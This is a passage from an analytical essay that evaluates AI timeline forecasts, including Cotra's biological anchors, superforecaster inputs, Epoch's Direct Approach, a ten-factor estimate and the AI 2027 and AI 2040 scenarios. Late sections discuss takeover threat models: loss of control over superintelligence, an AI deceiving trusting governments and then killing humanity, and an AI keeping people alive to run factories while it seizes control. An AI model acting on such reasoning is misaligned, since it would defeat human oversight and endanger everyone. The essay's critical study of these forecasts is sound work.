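In the Astral Codex Ten article, Scott Alexander changed several of Cotra's inputs at once. He lowered the maximum share of national income that anyone would spend on training from 1% to 0.1%, cut economic growth from 3% to 2%, and assumed that the price of computation halves every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5. These three changes delay transformative AI. He also assumed faster software progress and gave more weight to the childhood estimate, which both bring it forward. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and Alexander concluded that the changes "don't really do much".

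This result is weak evidence that the model is robust, because the changes to its inputs partly cancelled out. Changing every input to make the forecast later, and then every input to make it earlier, would have shown how far the forecast could move each way.

A Monte Carlo simulation can include these extremes only if the model treats its inputs as uncertain. Cotra used a wide range for the training requirement but single values for the growth rates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that the final distribution therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty and would be much wider if the growth rates varied too. A wider distribution would have included more of both early and late dates. With Cotra's values, the chance that anyone could afford the necessary computation by 2030 was about 8%.

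### The tournament's forecasts in Cotra's model

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about catastrophic risks. Some of the questions closely resembled the inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, puts the superforecasters' median answers into that model.

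| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Software halves the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With these inputs, the median date was about 2090. Cotra's own median was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. Hadshar also set all the inputs to the aggressive ends of the superforecasters' 90% ranges, which gave about 2065, and then to the conservative ends, which gave a date after 2100.

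Growth in spending made the biggest difference, followed by the price of computation. If the rates in the table held until 2050, Cotra's numbers would allow a training run of about 4 × 10³³ operations, and the superforecasters' numbers about 2 × 10²⁸. The superforecasters' lower starting point accounts for a factor of about 155 in this gap, and their slower growth for a further factor of about 1,500. On their numbers, the most expensive training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million. Hadshar reports that many superforecasters took current costs and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what a company might be willing to pay for transformative AI.

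Some of the gap comes from how the questions were framed. The tournament asked about the retail price of a chip, but Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. The software question covered only image recognition, where progress may be easier than in AI as a whole, and its answers stopped at 2030. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the relevant questions.

Hadshar calculated the date of 2090 by putting the superforecasters' answers to separate tournament questions into a model afterwards. The superforecasters did not forecast that date themselves, whereas FutureSearch's forecasters knowingly adopted a method from *AI 2027*. Nobody asked the superforecasters how much computation transformative AI would need, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for that input. Their comments suggest that they would have rejected some of the model's assumptions.

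When asked directly, the superforecasters were much more sceptical. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%. The survey used a demanding definition of transformative AI: a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. But the same people gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, which is still far below 35%, so most of their disagreement with Cotra probably concerned something other than the inputs Hadshar replaced.

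They were not entirely consistent either, giving such growth a median chance of 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses a test of imitation instead of a comparison with brains. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) explains the test as a game in which a judge reads scientific text and decides whether a scientist or a language model wrote it. The better the model, the more text the judge must read to be 90% sure. A scaling law, a measured relation between a model's size, training data and performance, gives k(C), the amount of text an ideal judge would need for a model trained with C operations.

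People are slower than an ideal judge by some factor φ, so they need φ × k(C). Epoch AI assumes that a model can do science as well as people once a human judge would need more than ψ, roughly the length of a scientific paper. The condition is:

φ × k(C) ≥ ψ

Epoch AI then projects when someone will be able to afford that much training. It treats the requirement as an upper bound, because AI might automate science or transform the economy before it can imitate scientists this well.

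Convergence Analysis changed the two uncertain numbers in the condition one at a time. The website draws random samples, so its results vary slightly between runs.

| Change | How much harder the condition becomes, at the middle of the range | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| None (people are 6.6 to 433 times slower) | – | 2033 |
| People are 5 to 100 times slower | 2.4 times | 2039 |
| The text must be ten times as long | 10 times | 2057 |
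| People are 2 to 5 times slower | 17 times | 2076 |

Convergence Analysis listed φ and ψ as two separate sensitivities, but they affect the forecast only through their ratio, ψ/φ. Raising both numbers tenfold would leave the forecast unchanged. The middle column shows how much each change raises the ratio, and larger increases give later dates. This comparison is rough because the changes to φ also alter the width of its range. A list of influential inputs can therefore count the same uncertainty twice when two of them act through one ratio.

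More optimistic assumptions had little effect. The earliest median that Convergence Analysis could get was 2025, because the website ruled out any requirement that the largest training run of the time had already met. This limit excluded dates that had passed, so the small effect does not show that the model is robust to optimistic assumptions.

Even the best-measured input, the scaling law, could move the forecast by a decade. Epoch AI tried to reproduce the law, which came from the AI company DeepMind, and found that the formula did not fit DeepMind's own data. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected numbers into another version of the model, the median moved from 2054 to 2044, and the chance of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%.

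Hadshar also used the tournament's forecasts as inputs to the Direct Approach. The expert column includes specialists in other risks, about a third of the experts who answered these questions.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from software | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
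| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070, from the survey | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Growth in spending again explained the largest share of the difference, closely followed by software progress. The forecasters' direct answers were again far below the model's results. Epoch AI didn't endorse its own dates either. It said its defaults extended past trends and did not represent its staff's overall views.

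Together, the two exercises allow a rough comparison between changing the inputs and changing the model.

| | Modellers' inputs | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 2050 | about 2090 |
| Direct Approach | 2036 | 2065 |

Replacing the inputs delays the forecast date by 40 years in one model and 29 in the other. Replacing the model but keeping the same inputs changes the date by 14 or 25 years, depending on whose inputs are used. So the inputs seem to matter more here, but the model's structure still matters a lot. The comparison is imperfect because Hadshar replaced the hardware inputs only in Cotra's model, and both models assume that enough computation will produce transformative AI.

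### The tournament's inputs against events

Two of the superforecasters' inputs soon looked too low. Epoch AI estimated that by 2023 a dollar bought more computation than either the superforecasters or Cotra had forecast, and its estimate was outside the superforecasters' 90% range. Epoch AI also put the cost of the largest training run at $60 million, while the superforecasters had expected $35 million at the end of 2024.

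Taken together, their forecasts for price and spending imply that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵. OpenAI is rumoured to have finished GPT-4's main training seven months before its release. If so, a run of roughly the size forecast for 2024 was complete by August 2022, while the tournament was still going on.

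In 2023, Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run in 2025 looked more than ten times too high. She had already become less confident in it in 2022. But her faster growth rates were closer to what followed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her rates with Epoch AI's figures, which cover 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. The table adds the rates implied by the superforecasters' answers.

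| Yearly growth | Superforecasters | Cotra | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest run | 1.3 times | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Software efficiency | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 2.0 times | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The superforecasters did slightly better than Cotra on software and much worse on physical compute. Their compute figures are averages for 2024 to 2050, so a long slowdown could still bring the actual average down towards their forecasts.

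Their implied $300 million for 2050 already looks far too low, though. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* implies a cost of about $36,000 per H100-equivalent in 2025, including the data centre. At that price, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would cost about $60 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, using a tenth of it for three months would cost about $300 million.

On a logarithmic scale, software progress explains about three quarters of the gap between Cotra's figure for growth in effective compute and Epoch AI's. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. Her estimate relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder for a general AI than for a narrow task. Astral Codex Ten argues that the study misled her because software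 improves faster at the frontier than on easy tasks that researchers have already mastered.

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's, and got a forecast of AGI in 2030. Alexander says this "matches the current vibes" and takes it as a sign that Cotra's approach was sound apart from one or two numbers. Agreement with current opinion is weak support, since AGI has not arrived and Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*. A reader of the retrospective suggested another explanation, that Cotra's date was partly shaped by what seemed respectable in 2020. If she had assumed faster software progress, she might have chosen other inputs that brought the date back to around 2050. A sensitivity analysis can't rule this out, because it holds the other inputs fixed.

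### When the structure decides the answer

An input that barely affects the result can also be a sign of a problem with the model. The *AI 2027* curve, for example, gave nearly the same date even with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. Nostalgebraist made a similar complaint about Cotra's report, arguing that the elaborate model's result depended mostly on the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper. In this view, if they do, somebody can eventually afford any amount of training, even a rerun of evolution, so the biological detail adds little.

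The hardware test contradicts the strongest version of this complaint, because the model still gives a 34% chance by 2100 even if hardware never improves. But it supports a broader version. Cotra's husband explained that the report spreads its probability over about 20 orders of magnitude of computation, or around 5 percentage points for each. Once a forecaster has chosen that range, growth rates determine only how fast the forecast moves through it. Growth of 3.6 times a year adds about 3 points annually, and growth of 10.7 times adds about 5. The different anchors largely average out, and Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

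The modellers mostly accept this description but deny that it is a flaw. If nobody knows how much computation is needed, a wide spread accurately reflects that ignorance. The finding that companies will probably cross much of the range this century is still informative. Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on the date.

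That is a reasonable defence of a rough range, but it doesn't help someone who needs to choose between 2035 and 2050, and Cotra's report was often cited for its median.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the range itself. He pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts, and that nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect AI to need as much computation as a brain. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had similarly compared the computing power of machines and brains, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 2008, computers reached the computing power he expected, but human-level AI didn't follow.

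Karnofsky replied that computation is a better measure than electricity because AI has improved systematically as computation has grown. If AI had improved in the same way as its power use grew, and had begun to recognise speech and images as that use approached the brain's, he would also take an estimate based on watts seriously. His reply answers the comparison with electricity, but it depends on the trend continuing up to human level.

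Yudkowsky also doubted that a steady rate of software progress could represent new ideas. Cotra's rate implies that software became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If software progress consisted only of such efficiency gains, researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the computation could have matched the AI of 2021, and Yudkowsky thought this plainly false. One defender answered that older methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of computation, and that much of a new method's value comes from its ability to use more. This explains the history fairly well, but it also means that a reviewer cannot use a single efficiency figure to judge whether current methods will keep improving until they reach transformative AI.

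According to Astral Codex Ten, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared by 2026, and existing methods had mostly kept improving predictably as computation increased. His expectation that AI would come earlier than Cotra's median now looks better than his reason for it.

A reviewer can test some structural objections by rewriting the model, as Davidson did when he added AI's contribution to its own research. Other objections are harder to turn into code. The Direct Approach assumes that if people can't tell an AI's scientific writing from a scientist's, the AI is as good at science as a scientist. None of its sliders can show what happens if that assumption is false.

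A model's structure also determines which inputs seem important. Cotra's model takes its requirement from biology, so learning that software improves threefold a year rather than 1.3-fold brings the date much closer. The AI Futures Model extends past progress, so the same discovery also raises the requirement, which cancels most of the benefit. A reviewer's finding about how much software progress matters may therefore be correct for one model but not the other.

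## Political and economic premises, and how probabilities combine

Some reviewers count the separate events a forecast requires instead of examining the models. If there are enough of them, the forecast looks very unlikely even when each event is plausible. This method can expose overconfidence, but it can also make almost any future look impossible.

### The conjunction problem

A scenario can't be more probable than any one event in it, which is known as the conjunction problem. Adding detail therefore makes a scenario less likely to come true, even though it often makes the scenario more convincing. To find a scenario's probability, a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of its events, as Carlsmith did with his six premises. If five events each have a 70% chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

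An outcome can be likely even when every story that leads to it is unlikely. Suppose a family renovates its kitchen. There is a 10% chance that the plumber falls ill, a 20% chance that the replacement then damages the floor, and a 50% chance that new tiles take two months to arrive. The chance that all three happen is 1%. But if ten unrelated problems could each delay the work, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The family should therefore plan for a delay without assuming a particular cause.

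A reviewer who multiplied the probabilities of all the events in *AI 2027*, from the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 to the committee's final choice, would get a number close to zero. That number would have little bearing on when a superhuman coder will arrive, because one could arrive without any theft.

Counting paths can also make an outcome look too likely. An outcome can't be more likely than a premise that every path to it depends on. For example, ten ways for a superintelligence to take control would all fail if nobody built a superintelligence, so listing ten doesn't show that at least one will probably work. These shared premises are therefore the best targets for a review.

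### Ten factors for transformative AGI by 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded.

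| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
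| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The two forecasters gave their lowest probability to the premise about cost. They used the human brain as their guide and estimated that it performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would need a rate within four orders of magnitude of that, in either direction. They also estimated that computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains, and expected hardware improvements to close the gap by no more than two orders of magnitude within 15 years.

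The next table shows how the result moves when a reader changes their numbers.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| No derailments of any kind | 1.1% |
| 50% instead of 16% for cost | 1.2% |
| The same, with 80% for faster learning and 80% for chips and electricity | 4.3% |
| Every factor 10 percentage points lower | 0.03% |
| Every factor 10 points higher, up to 100% | 2.3% |
| Half the doubt removed from every factor | 12% |

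In the last row, 60% becomes 80% and 16% becomes 58%. The result is 30 times higher, although no single factor has risen more than fourfold. Small errors in the same direction therefore compound, and someone who sets every probability slightly too low will get a product that is far too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" and invited readers to enter their own, though they thought it would be difficult to get above 10%.

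### Is the multiplication fair?

Part of the low result comes from the definition. The contest asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI already deployed at scale by 2043, for at most $25 an hour including robot bodies and a share of the training cost. An AI as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers would not count if it cost too much to run. They defended the price limit as generous because most people in the world earn much less than $25 an hour. They also thought transformative AGI was rather likely by 2100.

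The 0.4% is therefore a poor argument against *AI 2027*. A superhuman coder needs no robot body and would not meet this definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also point out that an AI that wiped out humanity in a single attack would not have to be cheap or good at every job. They excluded such attacks because they understood the contest to be about AI that does ordinary work in bulk.

They considered two further objections themselves. One is that they might have missed other paths to the same result. They compare technology to a foggy forest where boulders block many of the paths, but a traveller needs only one clear path. They answer that their steps are general enough to cover almost any path. They acknowledge only one firm assumption, which seems safe, that transformative AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on ordinary semiconductor chips from expensive factories.

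Their second step is less general than they suggest. They argue that people learn many skills over years of practice and feedback, so AGI must find a faster way to learn. But a company could train one AI as slowly as a person learns and then copy it. Ten years of surgical training could then produce as many AI surgeons as there are chips to run them, instead of one human surgeon. This path doesn't need the second step, though it would have to start by about 2033.

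The other objection is that the steps tend to succeed or fail together, so the product of their separate probabilities is much too low. The two forecasters replied that they had allowed for this. They expected a world on its way to transformative AGI to build chip factories and power plants faster, have much cheaper and more efficient chips, and face higher risks of regulation, war and engineered pandemics.

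That procedure is right but hard to carry out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI becomes very good at research, that this would raise each of the first five steps to 90%, and that the paper's numbers apply otherwise. If the first three steps have succeeded, there is an 83% chance that AI research is the reason. The fourth step should then get about 85% instead of 60%, and the fifth about 85% instead of 46%. The final answer rises from 0.4% to 4.8%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would greatly speed up progress in hardware, so they would reject the assumption. But their result depends heavily on that doubt, and their table has no line for it.

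### What events have tested since 2023

More evidence bears on the cost estimate than on the others. Performing 10²⁰ operations a second, the paper's figure for the brain, takes about 100,000 H100s at full speed. If each copy of an AI needed that much computation, OpenAI's entire stock of chips at the end of 2025 could have run about 17 copies. The company was in fact serving millions of people with models that could do some programming tasks that take a person hours. This kind of work evidently needs far less computation than the paper's figure, though the same may not be true of every job.

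The choice of estimate for the brain's computation matters more than any plausible change in hardware prices. Dean's cost of about $36,000 per H100-equivalent comes to 82 cents an hour over five years, excluding electricity, so $25 an hour pays for about 30 of them. Together they perform 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is about 30 times Cotra's estimate for a brain but only a few thousandths to a few hundredths of a percent of the figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used.

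Chip production has also grown quickly, with the stock roughly tripling in 2025. The fifth step's success still depends on how much computation AGI needs. The paper's examples range from 100,000 silicon wafers, which would be easy to make, to a billion, which would be almost impossible. Low computing needs would make both the third and fifth steps easier.

No war, pandemic or depression had stopped AI development by late 2026. If the risk of all five derailments were spread evenly over the 20 years, avoiding them for the first three and a half would raise the chance of avoiding them for the whole period from 38% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the risks of regulation and war to rise as AGI came closer, so the increase should be smaller than that. The steps on robots and on learning across nearly all jobs are still unresolved.

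### The premises of AI 2040

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo and colleagues state several of their premises at the start:

- AI companies will probably build AI that is smarter than people within 1 to 10 years.
- The companies have no adequate plan for controlling it.
- The winner of the race will not have much of a lead, and will not slow down on its own to reduce the risk.
- If the race continues, people will lose control of AI systems as these become superintelligent.
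- If a company does keep control, a tiny group or even one person will have unprecedented power for some months.

The last two premises describe separate routes to a bad result. Suppose the chance of losing control is 40%, and the chance of a dangerous concentration of power if people keep control is 50%. The chance of one or the other is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. A critic who shows that AI will probably obey its makers has therefore answered only part of the case for the plan. Both routes depend on superintelligence arriving soon, so showing that it is 50 years away would answer nearly all of the case.

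The conjunction problem is more serious for the proposed remedy than for the warning. One reader told Kokotajlo that an honest estimate of such a wish list's chances would be too low to be worth thinking about, because the plan first needs an extraordinarily rational American government. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the plan "plausible enough to aim for" in their launch announcement. An unlikely plan can still be worth trying if every alternative is worse, just as a patient may choose an operation with a 10% chance of recovery. The comparison also has to include the cases in which the plan starts and then fails.

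If the deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57% chance of surviving the 11 years to 2040. At 10% a year, that would fall to 31%. According to Forethought, computing power under the plan grows about 100-fold by 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040, while software progress is paused from around 2030. A collapse in the last year would therefore restart the race with nearly 10,000 times as much computing power.

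Thomas Larsen, the scenario's first author, wants other people to write competing scenarios. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) complains that other proposals for managing the arrival of superintelligence are too abstract to reveal their difficulties. Comparing several scenarios would also let readers see which results depend on one sequence of events and which recur across scenarios.

### Ngo's critique

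Ngo, the critic the AI Futures Project paid, finds *AI 2040* hard to assess because he thinks it is neither a forecast nor a set of recommendations, but what he calls an optimistic forecast. Readers can't easily tell which events the group wants, which it merely accepts, and which it dislikes but included for realism.

Ngo's main example, which appears in the title, is the scenario's schedule for handing control to AI. The study of how to make AI safe becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and humanity hands over control to them in 2040. Ngo would prefer a far slower handover, because most people could not understand and agree to such a change in two years. The scenario's writers may privately agree and think that nothing slower is politically possible, but the format does not distinguish what they prefer from what they think is possible. He advised them to remove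 every date after the deal. He also worries that when a safety group presents five centuries of scientific progress in five years as a slowdown, it makes real caution look extreme.

A reader replied that supplements discuss how desirable the policies are and explain the handover in detail. The group's distinction between a recommended plan and its predicted effects also helps, but the handover doesn't fit neatly into either category because people in the story choose to make it. Ngo is right that someone who hears only the title will probably assume 2040 is the recommended date.

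Ngo also objects to the assumption that the United States and China will race. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence, and to make their leaders cautious. American Republicans fear censorship by technology companies, and Democrats fear the power of people such as Elon Musk. China's leaders care more about stability than American leaders do, and widespread access to powerful AI could help their population express discontent. Ngo thinks that constant talk of a race could help start one. In his view, an international deal would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic regulation.

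This objection affects the plan more than it affects the dates in a scenario that has no plan. It also depends on timing, because voters and party leaders can respond to AI only if its effects reach them before a company automates its own research. If takeoff happens in secret within a year, as in *AI 2027*, there may be no domestic backlash until it is too late. Ngo recognises this connection, and thinks the group underrates his political points because it expects superintelligence so soon.

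That leads to his third objection, that the scenario accepts a fast takeoff too readily. Ngo thinks that if people 10 or 20 years ago had seen today's AI test scores, most would have expected them to come with mass unemployment among office workers, huge scientific breakthroughs or AI systems with great political power. None of these has happened, and he thinks anyone who forecasts sudden change should explain why this gap between test scores and real-world effects won't continue.

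He offers three possible causes. AI may rely on memory more than people do, so it does better on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. The economy may contain "weak links", steps that AI can't speed up and that hold back everything else. Large amounts of clever work may also yield little progress, as he thinks happened in psychology, where brilliant researchers produced many findings that others could not repeat. Ngo expects that in 10 to 20 years, control over AI will matter about as much to world politics as control over the American or Chinese military does now. That change would be rapid by historical standards but much slower than the one in *AI 2040*.

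Kokotajlo replied that he was sympathetic to Ngo's other criticisms but rejected the charge that the group had accepted fast takeoff uncritically. He pointed to his published predictions since 2021 about AI's abilities and its effects on society, which he considers fairly accurate overall. AI has mattered less in political persuasion than he expected but has contributed more to economic growth, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He also argued that AI companies' use of AI in their own research is a real effect, and probably the most important one.

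Another reader thought Ngo had chosen the wrong scores. This reader argued that people told to expect AI to manage three-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by mid-2026 might have predicted roughly the revenue that coding tools now earn, and no upheaval. In the reader's view, people misjudged how easily AI could pass exams and solve contest problems, and time horizons are a better guide. Ngo answered that systems able to pass nearly every old test of language and vision are not narrow in the earlier sense of the word, so the surprise still needs explaining.

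Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful, which weakens the claim that test scores mean little. It is weaker evidence for a fast takeoff, because customers can pay a lot for a tool that still needs people at every important step. Kokotajlo's point about research is more relevant, but it depends on how much faster AI research now goes, which measurements have not settled.

### Economic objections

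James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth, is willing to consider the scenario's technological argument but finds its economics weak. *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026) adapts a courtroom rule about lying witnesses and suggests that one plainly absurd key premise is enough to treat a whole scenario as absurd. That rule works when the conclusion depends on the premise. But a reader could reject the growth figures in *AI 2040* and still believe that a company will lose control of its AI.

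*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, rejects Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that American growth will rise from 2% to 10–15% a year and Elon Musk's that it will exceed 4% next year. The article predicts that AI will help in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American economy, but do little for care, construction or hospitality. If productivity doubles in that 20%, total output rises by only 20%.

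Whether a 20% gain is small depends on how long it takes. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth. That would bring growth close to Musk's 4%, though not next year. Amodei's 10% would require output after ten years to be more than twice what 2% growth would produce, and doubling a fifth of the economy could not achieve that.

The share of work that AI can do matters more than how well it does that share. Suppose people want all goods and services in fixed proportions, and workers whom AI replaces move to the remaining jobs. If AI does 20% of all work for free, output rises by only 25%, because people still have to do the other 80%. At 50% output doubles, at 90% it grows tenfold, and at 99% it grows 100-fold. The disagreement over growth between sceptics and the scenarios is largely about what AI will be able to do. Sceptics tend to imagine AI that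 stays near the low end of this range, while the scenarios describe superintelligence with robots that can also build houses.

Many economists expect modest growth even if AI advances very quickly. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey in which experts considered a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress by 2030. They expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. They also expected about 10 million fewer jobs, with the richest tenth of people holding 80% of all wealth.

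After working with GATE, its model of AI and the economy, Epoch AI now thinks explosive growth could happen in a wider range of cases than it previously thought. Its researchers worry that someone who keeps adding bottlenecks until the growth disappears may only be forcing the model to give the answer they expected. But GATE also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is 50 times the total commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Results that depend on investment so far from what companies actually do are weak evidence about the next few years.

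Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects the spread of AI to take time regardless of research progress. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that no company milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because whether an organisation can use AI depends on many things besides the AI's ability. He accepts that self-improving AI could break this pattern.

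None of this directly delays a superhuman coder, because in *AI 2027* research speeds up inside one company before the rest of the economy changes. The premise about funding matters more for the dates. The Korea Times author expects the $2.4 trillion AI build-out to end in a market crash, which would cut off the funds for chips and experiments. Kokotajlo's point about revenue is relevant to this risk, because companies with fast-growing sales can pay for more of their own chips.

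### Physical objections

The ending of *AI 2027* also makes claims about factories, freight and disease. Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, complains in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that writers spend tens of thousands of words on how a superintelligence might come to have the wrong goals, then explain the death of humanity in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh accepts that superintelligence is possible but argues that an AI can't copy the world's supply chains overnight, move enough material to build a civilisation of machines within a few years, or prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

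Kaveh thinks people who expect extinction treat the world as a chessboard, where you can be sure that a much better player will beat you without knowing which moves they will choose. But unlike chess moves, actions in the world take time, because materials such as steel have to be shipped. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a similar chasm between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. He says each side finds the other's intuition baffling.

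The timetable in *AI 2027* looks tight. The AI kills almost everyone at most about three years after becoming superintelligent, once it needs the space for its factories and solar panels. People can barely build one chip factory in that time.

But in the scenario, governments trust the AI and help it expand until it turns on them, so it doesn't start from nothing and can do much of its preparation in the open. A bioweapon also needs far less material than a robot economy. Greater intelligence can't overcome the physical limits on shipping speed, but it might find a plan that needs fewer ships.

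Supply chains would limit an AI most severely after an attack. An AI that killed people before its robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories would soon lose the machines it runs on. If robots couldn't do that work until 2045, a rational AI would have a strong reason to keep people alive until then. Kaveh's argument is therefore strong against extinction in 2030 but much weaker against an AI taking control by then, because the AI could have people keep the factories running.

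## Scoring forecasts and their critics against events

Nobody can check a claim about 2030 yet, but *AI 2027* also made many predictions about 2025 and 2026. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted. Nine months later, they and their colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace a company's researchers would probably arrive in 2027 after all.

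### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo give each numerical prediction a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

One way to calculate the ratio of actual to predicted pace is to compare times. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value around October, after six months, so the ratio is 2/6, or 0.33. Another way is to compare amounts. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the ratio is 0.19.

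The two forecasters then combined the ratios by category and got between 58% and 66%, depending on how they averaged. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. For example, if five predictions about chips each score 1 and a single prediction about research speed scores 0.4, the average over predictions is 0.9, while the average over the two categories is 0.7. Averaging by category prevents five measurements of nearly the same thing from having five times the weight of the sixth.

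In July 2026 they added a note that newer data put the pace at about 75%.

Dividing the scenario's timespan by the pace multiplier shows how long the same events would take at that pace, and so when they would end. December 2027 is about 2.7 years after April 2025, so at 65% of the scenario's pace the events take 4.2 years and end in mid-2029. The scenario's takeoff lasts all of 2027, and the table converts both its start and end dates.

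| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| As in the story | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 75% | summer 2027 | late 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 58% | spring 2028 | late 2029 |

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would last 18 months instead of 12. That extrapolation is safe only if the pace stays constant, which the scenario itself gives reasons to doubt. Software scores from 2025 contain almost no information about how fast AI will improve itself once it does the research. The supply of chips and researchers may also grow more slowly. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for that slower growth in their newer model, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

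A change of pace partway through the scenario would greatly shift the arrival date of superintelligence. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the world had covered about 11 months of it by July 2026 and had 21 left. From there, superintelligence would arrive in April 2028 at the scenario's full speed, or in January 2030 at half speed.

### What ran ahead and what fell behind

The table below uses both of the authors' gradings. The revenue figures for September 2026 come from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

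| *AI 2027* | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion | far ahead |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion | slightly ahead |
| 80% time horizon on a central run of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times that pace | on pace |
| Growth in computing power | close, though probably no training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 | mostly on pace |
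| China's best models six months behind | about seven months | about right |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | behind |
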